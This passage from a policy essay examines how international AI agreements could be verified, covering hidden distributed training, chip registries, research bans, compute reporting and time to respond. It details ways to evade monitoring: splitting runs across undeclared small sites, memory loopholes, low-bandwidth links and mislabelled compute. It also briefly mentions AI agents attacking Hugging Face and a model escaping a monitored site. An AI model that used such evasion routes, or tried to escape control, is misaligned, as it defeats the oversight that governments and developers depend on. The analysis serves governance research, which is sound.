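| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | about 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Grok 4 | In a large data centre | Not published | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

These internet runs were cheap by industry standards. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100s, which would have cost about $3.5 million to buy in 2025. About 155 H100s, costing about $5 million, could have done Covenant-72B's computation in one data centre in 90 days.

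Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computation to train as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI finds that the computation used in training runs over the internet has grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs of any kind. It still doesn't expect internet runs to catch up this decade, mainly because it thinks volunteer networks will struggle to collect enough chips. A government with a hidden stock of chips would not have this problem.

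### What a hidden network would cost

Training at many sites wastes computation because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges of updates. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run at 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a run at one site.

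*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer trying to evade the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. The developer has two years and an ordinary 100-megabit connection, and keeps no more than 16 H100-equivalents at each site so that it doesn't have to declare any of them.

| Computation, after losses from splitting the run | Sites | Chips | Cost of hardware | Well-planned run in one place that would give an equally good model |
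|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | about 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The figures in the last column are lower for the bigger runs because a small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more data than is efficient. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, Rahman estimates that splitting the training across sites costs about three times as much as doing it in one place.

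The estimates for small networks are more reliable than those for large ones. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses only twice as much computation as training Covenant-72B did, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 200 times as much. Rahman estimated the efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model and extrapolated them to thousands.

The largest network would also be hard to run in secret. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 75,000 chips would have about 36 failures a day, and technicians would have to keep visiting thousands of secret sites. If a verifier had a 0.1% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, it would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. The network of 34 sites would have a failure only once every four days, and the same verifier would have a 3% chance of finding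 at least one site.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distributed training could make the largest runs physically undetectable within a decade. Runs near 10²⁴ FLOP can probably be hidden this way already. Splitting a run near 10²⁶ FLOP across many sites is still an expensive and risky way to hide it, but that would change as compute requirements fell. If they fell threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in just over four years. A developer could then split the training across two sites instead of 4,706.

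### Can verifiers keep up?

A registry of chips could still work when searches for buildings no longer do. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working as the limit falls, because a registry follows each chip wherever it is. Splitting a training run across sites also requires more chips in total, which makes it harder to keep them all off a registry.

But the registry would have to include almost every chip. The 544 chips in Rahman's middle example are less than 0.003% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count. A registry that missed one chip in 10,000 would leave out about 2,000. If training needed so little computing power that consumer graphics cards became useful for it, governments would have to track those too, and Barnett thinks limits based on computing power would probably become unworkable.

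The definition of a small site also matters. Fifty older A100 chips have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but about three times as much memory, so they can hold a larger model without exceeding the limit. Rahman therefore recommends limiting memory as well as speed. Monitoring internet traffic looks much less promising, because each site could need less than 40 megabits a second, which is slower than the average American household's connection.

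Chips in a hidden stock will eventually wear out. If hardware failed at Meta's rate and every failure destroyed a chip, the stock would shrink by about 16% a year and lose half its chips in four years. In practice, technicians could repair some of them. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, each remaining chip would be worth 81 of today's after four years, so the surviving half could do what would now take about 40 times the original stock. Even without repairs, the stock's training capacity would fall only if methods improved by less than about 19% a year.

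Another reply is that better defences could make a given ability less dangerous. If companies fix the flaws in their software, a model that can break into computers today may do little damage in five years, and governments could leave the limit unchanged. Large developers would also reach each dangerous ability first, which would give others time to prepare before small groups caught up.

Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may stay much cheaper than the defences against them. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a while. A ban on large training runs would also remove the early warning that comes from an open project reaching the dangerous ability first. Better defences are worth having under any agreement, but they would have to improve very quickly to offset a threefold gain every year.

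### Could an agreement ban the research?

Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research that makes small violations possible. Their draft agreement covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or greatly reduce the computation they need;
- methods for training outside monitored sites;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

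Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. An international office would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the office review it. Nobody could carry out, fund, publish or teach prohibited research.

Research on training methods would be even harder to monitor than the biological research that the Biological Weapons Convention does not ban. A germ laboratory has freezers and sealed rooms and buys nutrients for its bacteria, while a person working on a training method may need only a computer.

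New ideas have to be tested, and testing can leave a trace. Epoch AI cites a researcher who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and found that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. The draft agreement requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP, so a secret team would struggle to find out which of its ideas work at large scale.

However, researchers can learn a lot from small tests. In the experiments on the origin of algorithmic progress, the transformer was already 26 times as efficient as an older design at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. One H100 can do that much computing in little more than a minute. Those researchers knew which design to test, and a secret team would not, but no system for monitoring chips would detect a test that small.

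The draft therefore relies mostly on watching people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations whose work resembled restricted research. Each government would also have an agency to penalise violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. The draft includes one physical check, in which inspectors would examine the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows. An unfamiliar method in one of these runs would be evidence that somebody had done banned research.

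Watching people is more practical if only a few need to be watched. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Suppose 50 researchers join a secret project, and checks expose half of them but wrongly flag 1% of everyone else monitored. A verifier monitoring the 5,000 would flag about 75 people, a third of them correctly. If it had to monitor all 70,000, it would flag about 725, only 3% of them correctly.

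A government could avoid these checks by recruiting people nobody was watching. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret effort, but concede that a small one might need only a few researchers and common hardware. Barnett adds that states unwilling to admit inspectors to military data centres may also refuse them access to classified research. If they did, even a state with no secret programme could not prove that it had none.

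Publication is much easier to monitor, because a method must be public before strangers can use it. Some of the precedents Scher and colleagues cite restrict publication. Since 1946, for example, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default, whoever produces it. A ban on publishing would mostly hold back small groups, which depend on other people's methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers' private techniques can change the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of up to 61, so unpublished methods may spread slowly. A ban would hold back a large state with its own scientists less, and nobody could withdraw what Marin and others have already published.

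Nobody has measured how much a research ban would slow progress. After consulting the people who drafted the agreement, Rahman assumed the same yearly gains as Parshall, 50% in training methods and 6% in chips. At those rates, the power needed for the 42-megawatt run would fall to 10 megawatts in about three years instead of one, and to 0.1 megawatts in about 13 years instead of four. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that even a ban that missed some secret work could give verifiers many more years in which searching for buildings would be useful. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

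Interviews and job records would be far less useful if AI systems did the research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of advancing AI much on their own, but a year later Barnett described companies as racing to automate AI research. A secret project with a few chips to run a model capable of this research would not need most of the researchers a verifier was watching, so the agreement would also have to monitor how AI models are used.

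## Should an agreement ban use, development or both?

Governments that want to limit AI can choose how early to step in. They can forbid particular uses without restricting training, ask for notice of large training runs, or stop such runs. The table compares five designs by what a verifier would have to detect, how soon, and which secrets the checks might expose. The designs are listed roughly in order of how much they restrict.

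| Design | What the verifier has to detect | How soon | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on specified uses | A forbidden use, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | Soon after the use, or before it if a single use could be disastrous | Command systems and weapons software |
| Advance declaration of large training runs (Daley) | An undeclared run above the threshold | Before the run ends | How much computing a country can mobilise, and which sites do military work |
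| Verified reports on computing (Lifland; Dean and Larsen) | Research under a false label, and unreported chips | Within weeks | Companies' research projects |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Hidden chips, and forbidden work at monitored sites | Years for hidden chips, days or weeks for monitored sites | Nearly everything the chips do, including customers' conversations |
| Near-halt (Scher and colleagues) | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, unapproved runs above 10²², small groups of hidden chips, banned research | Before a fairly small run ends | The same, and what individual researchers are working on |

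### Banning a few specified uses

The United States and China already have an understanding of the narrowest type. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on this understanding with official talks about other military uses of AI. A speaker on a July 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a national security law publication, said that as far as anyone knew, President Trump had not rescinded the understanding.

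Neither side can check whether the other is keeping this promise. Inspectors would have to examine the systems that carry launch orders, which are among a nuclear power's most closely guarded secrets. The promise was probably possible without inspectors because neither leader had much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war.

Other military uses of AI are more tempting to governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* identifies workable ways to verify some AI agreements, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. A data centre stays in one place and a government can let inspectors into part of it, but showing a drone's software to a rival could help the rival defeat the drone.

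Releasing a model to the public is much easier to observe. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that much of the harm from advanced AI would come after release, when people use models maliciously on a large scale. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay that finds "no comparable analog" to such a release in nuclear weapons. Governments could ban the release of models above some level of ability, and a rival could check compliance by trying the products on sale. But the ban would leave companies and ministries free to use the same models in private.

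### Declaring large training runs in advance

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each have to declare any training run above a set size before it began. An undeclared run would be a violation, but the agreement would not limit how much either side could train.

National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large groups of chips to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A technical office run by both governments would receive some of these records and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence. If something didn't match, the office could ask for managed access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

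Daley admits that a warning is a weaker bargain than a limit on what AI can do. A warning would keep both sides from being surprised, and it suits rivals who both expect any lead to be temporary. A leading side that thought its lead could become permanent would gain from surprise and have little reason to give notice. Daley assumes, without arguing for it, that both sides want the deal.

The declarations would also miss some progress, because developers can make a trained model solve harder problems without a new training run by letting it do more computing for each answer. Daley argues that training is worth monitoring for now, but expects the agreement to need new measures later.

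### Reporting how companies divide their computing

The AI Futures Project proposes a step that companies could take without a treaty. Each would report regularly how much of its computing went to AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. In Dean and Larsen's version, this takes four steps:

1. The company logs every job, with the chips and hours it used. For research, the log includes the code and data; for use of a model, it includes the model and the amount of text.
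2. AI systems and staff sort the jobs into work that makes AI more capable and work that doesn't, and estimate how much computing was idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it has labelled as not advancing capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Reports make it possible to check whether a limit is being followed, though they forbid nothing themselves. Lifland gives the example of a rule that at most 10% of computing may go to AI research. He argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs such reports, because a company could otherwise evade almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. It could evade even a rule requiring safety measures by turning them off on those chips.

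Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that more thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Executives might still lie, staff might deceive the executives, or a company might gradually relabel its research without anyone telling an outright lie. They therefore want misreporting to carry legal liability, which could be done by making the figures part of a company's financial disclosures.

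Reports with an error of 6% could support a slowdown, but not a ban. Suppose the error is 6% of a company's total computing. A company that had promised to cut capabilities work from 66% of its computing to 20% might really be using 26% for it, which would still be a large reduction. But if the company had a million H100-equivalents, 6% would be 60,000 of them, enough for nearly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is almost 200 times the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow.

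### Sharing control of the chips

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommendation for the United States and China, would put the chips themselves under joint supervision. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare.

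Companies would keep training and selling models, but under a capability ceiling that both governments raised at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at models about as capable as the best human experts. They would then spend up to a decade using those models to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

The plan lets AI development continue partly because the group doesn't expect an agreement to last forever. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran little more than two years after it took effect. A long halt would also give a hidden project time to catch up, although the group estimates this would take more than ten years.

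*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan explains how each government would see what the other was computing but not how they would decide what to forbid. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi gives way. Meanwhile, each country could destroy the other's computing but would lose its own as a result. The critic doubts that either country would accept this position without knowing how they would settle disputes.

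One of the plan's writers replied that they had left the rules loose on purpose, would welcome better ones, and thought even a loose arrangement would be safer than none. The objection still matters for verification, because an inspector can't report a violation of a rule the parties haven't agreed on.

The critic is also alarmed by how much the governments would see. Nearly all business and politics would rely on AI systems, and auditors would have physical access to most of what people typed into them. Services guaranteed to keep no record of customers' conversations could use at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. The writer replied that the plan would still work if these private services had a much larger share of the computing power.

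### Stopping large runs altogether

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models but halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. Their draft limits new models and also caps further training of existing ones at 10²³ FLOP. Without this cap, a developer could keep improving an old model and claim that it had never trained a new one.

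The draft also means that verifiers don't have to establish a developer's motives. Any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the limits counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, whether an activity is banned depends on its purpose, so a government with a suspicious fermenter can say that it is making vaccines.

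Scher and colleagues favor banning development instead of use because they expect controlling use to need more invasive measures than controlling training. Once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm, governments have to control everyone who might run it. They seem to be right, since a month of training on ten thousand chips should be easier to detect than an afternoon of use on a single server.

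They concede that the drawbacks are serious. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and a government could misuse the monitoring to control its own people. Two countries also could not maintain a pause alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before someone else did, so the coalition would have to press other countries to join. It would start with diplomacy and sanctions but might later disrupt a project by other means.

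### Would there be time to respond?

A limit on development works only if governments can detect a violation, agree on what they have found and respond before the violator finishes its model. The next table covers a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, using construction and training times from earlier examples. It assumes that governments take one month to agree and two months to respond, which is fast compared with Syria or Iraq.

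| What the violator does | Time until the model is ready | Latest useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a secret site in two years, then trains for 90 days | 27 months | Month 24 |
| Builds a secret site in 122 days, as xAI did openly, then trains for 90 days | 7 months | Month 4 |
| Trains for 90 days at an existing site | 3 months | The first day |
| Uses every chip at a site like Colossus 2 | Under 3 days | Before the run starts |

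A state that has to build a new site gives the others the most time to respond, and satellite images are most useful during construction. If the state uses an existing site, there is no time for ordinary diplomacy. Daley therefore wants checks throughout training, a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run, and penalties that the parties have agreed on in advance, starting with closer inspection or the loss of access to the other side's market.

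A stricter limit shrinks the margin further. Colossus 2 has enough chips to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under 40 minutes, although nobody could spread such a small run efficiently across a million chips. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. If models become dangerous only far above 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator that crosses the limit would still need more training to build one, which gives the other parties time to respond.

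Governments could also make a violation take longer. Scher and colleagues discuss dismantling the existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using today's models. Because the chips would remain, a government could expel the inspectors and start training at once. Everyone would know about the violation immediately, but it would still be hard to stop.

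When training ends, the time left to intervene drops from months to hours. An ordinary 100-megabit connection could send a 100-gigabyte model off-site in a little over two hours, and someone could also carry it out on a portable drive. A model that has already been copied elsewhere would survive the bombing of the data centre, unlike centrifuges in a bombed plant.

A copied model still needs chips to run. A ministry could assess targets with one server, but running thousands of AI systems as researchers at once would take a data centre. Controlling chips therefore remains somewhat useful after a model has escaped, but mostly against uses that need a lot of computing.

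Under Plan A, connections out of monitored sites would be so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage drives. These measures should work against a thief or a model trying to escape. They would do much less against the government that owns the site, which could order the guards to stand aside.

### When can governments wait for the first violation?

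A ban on use relies on punishment after the fact. It deters a violator when:

gain from the first use < chance of punishment × cost of the punishment

If an attacker would gain 10 from using a weapon and lose 40 if punished, the chance of punishment must exceed 25% to deter the attack. Deterrence works well for poison gas on a battlefield because one attack rarely decides a war, and the victim usually knows who did it and can answer in kind or call on allies. If a single use could leave the victim unable to respond, the chance of punishment falls towards zero and a ban on use deters nobody, however easy the attack is to detect.

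Some uses of AI resemble gas in this respect. Hugging Face survived the attack by OpenAI's agents and knew within eleven days who was responsible. Governments could reasonably ban such attacks by states and rely on detecting them afterwards, as long as investigators can usually find the culprit. The misuse that worries Gibbons is harder to deter with a treaty, because the users might be thousands of private individuals in many countries, and police and courts would have to deal with them.

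Scher and colleagues think superintelligence is entirely different. They compare creating even one to an all-out nuclear war and argue that it must not happen even once, because there might be nobody left to impose a penalty. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower, but they may not have thought it negligible.

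*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, calls it misleadingly simple to compare the danger from AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It likens the danger instead to nuclear winter, the slower climatic harm that might follow a nuclear war, and warns that all-or-nothing thinking produced some of the most dangerous behaviour of the arms race. If the damage from AI builds up gradually, governments can watch it, learn and tighten the rules, so bans on use are much more useful than they would be if it came suddenly.

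The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI could go from a first harmful act to irreversible damage before governments reacted. No incident so far settles this. It is also unclear whether governments would recognise when they needed to react. The critic of Plan A points out that nuclear deterrence depends on radar that can detect incoming missiles, while the warning of a dangerous advance in AI might come from a panel of experts who are known for disagreeing with each other.

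This is a good argument for tying at least part of an agreement to something measurable, such as the size of a training run. Advance declaration looks like a sensible precaution, because it would provide some notice if the damage were sudden and would be a fairly small burden if the damage were gradual.

### Can better monitoring make a deal harder?

Daley's central claim is that the familiar difficulties of verification make each other worse in the case of AI. Data that show compliance also reveal other things. For example, repeated reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and equipment purchases. It could also store everything and reanalyse it in five years with better AI.

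A government that fears spying will hand over less information, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the first government's fear. A better verification tool can therefore make a deal less likely. For example, reports every two weeks would reveal a false label sooner than yearly reports, but they would also give a foreign analyst 26 glimpses of a company's plans each year.

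Daley argues that science alone never settled how much verification a nuclear test ban needed. The argument draws partly on political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Hiding a test in an underground cavity was a real possibility, but opponents of a ban made the most generous assumptions about how well hiding would work, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley expects similar disputes about how small a hidden training run verifiers must be able to detect.

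According to a more hopeful article on Lawfare, with the right cryptography one government could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result was correct, without revealing the data. Daley accepts that such a proof can limit what it reveals by itself. But it can't control what a rival infers from other sources, or determine how much remaining doubt a government should tolerate.

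History only partly supports Daley. The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963 went much as he describes, since new data about underground explosions led the American government to ask for more. But better satellites helped the superpowers agree on missile limits in the 1970s, and by 1987 they had accepted inspectors at each other's factories. Better monitoring has sometimes made agreement easier, so the loop Daley describes is a danger to plan for but needn't defeat every attempt.

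Daley proposes two ways to slow it. First, monitoring systems should let the inspected side confirm exactly what the inspectors collected and kept. Second, independent experts should test claims about evasion under conditions that both governments have accepted, so that nobody can raise an untested objection whenever a deal comes close. He points to the international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods for the nuclear test ban before governments agreed on it, though AI would need a much quicker process.

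### Worst cases and nuclear comparisons

Panda and McKeon warn against designing verification around the worst case. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and Panda and McKeon see similar fears that a superintelligence will escape control or that a rival will cross some AI threshold first. Governments are more likely to take costly precautions when they are unsure what an adversary can do. A government that plans for the worst case would probably reject all five designs, because none could find every hidden server.

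Scher and colleagues deliberately start from the worst case and regard even a 10% chance of extinction as intolerable. The two positions are partly compatible. A government that feared the worst could set a very low limit on training and still accept imperfect detection, because a fair chance of discovery is often enough to deter violations.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the nuclear comparison is a poor basis for AI policy because AI is a general-purpose technology and too different from nuclear technology. This matters for verification because nuclear inspectors visit a small, specialised industry, while inspectors of AI chips would have to visit banks, hospitals and film studios as well as AI companies.

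Panda has also criticised the nuclear comparison, but considers verification one of the areas where nuclear history offers some guidance. Daley borrows methods from that history but is wary of its strategy. Some Cold War treaties worked partly because both sides had accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. Countries that hope to win a lasting monopoly in AI lack that reason for restraint. LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

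### What governments have agreed so far

No government has accepted a verified limit on training. The closest thing to a negotiation is the AI dialogue that came out of the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks the dialogue among the summit's most important results, but notes that China announced it formally while the United States issued no matching statement.

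American think tanks have proposed more substantive goals for the dialogue. The Center for American Progress urged the two presidents to issue a joint statement on AI after talks in September, and the Institute for Progress wants officials to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Amodo reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers also asked the American government to back tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

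It is unclear whether China wants limits. Plan A assumes that China would accept them because it was falling behind. The plan's critic estimates the American lead at about eight months and doubts that a confident China would open its data centres because of it. The writer who replied to the critic concedes this point but adds that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up.

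On 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on what the two countries could verify. They examine how to turn broad aims into specific claims that somebody can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The paper does not bind either government, but joint technical work has prepared the way for agreements before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later their governments ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests.

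On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

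These auditors could eventually check reports on how the companies divide their computing, if the standards required such reports. But an audit of American companies for the American government gives China no way to verify what those companies are training, and it gives the United States no information about training in China.
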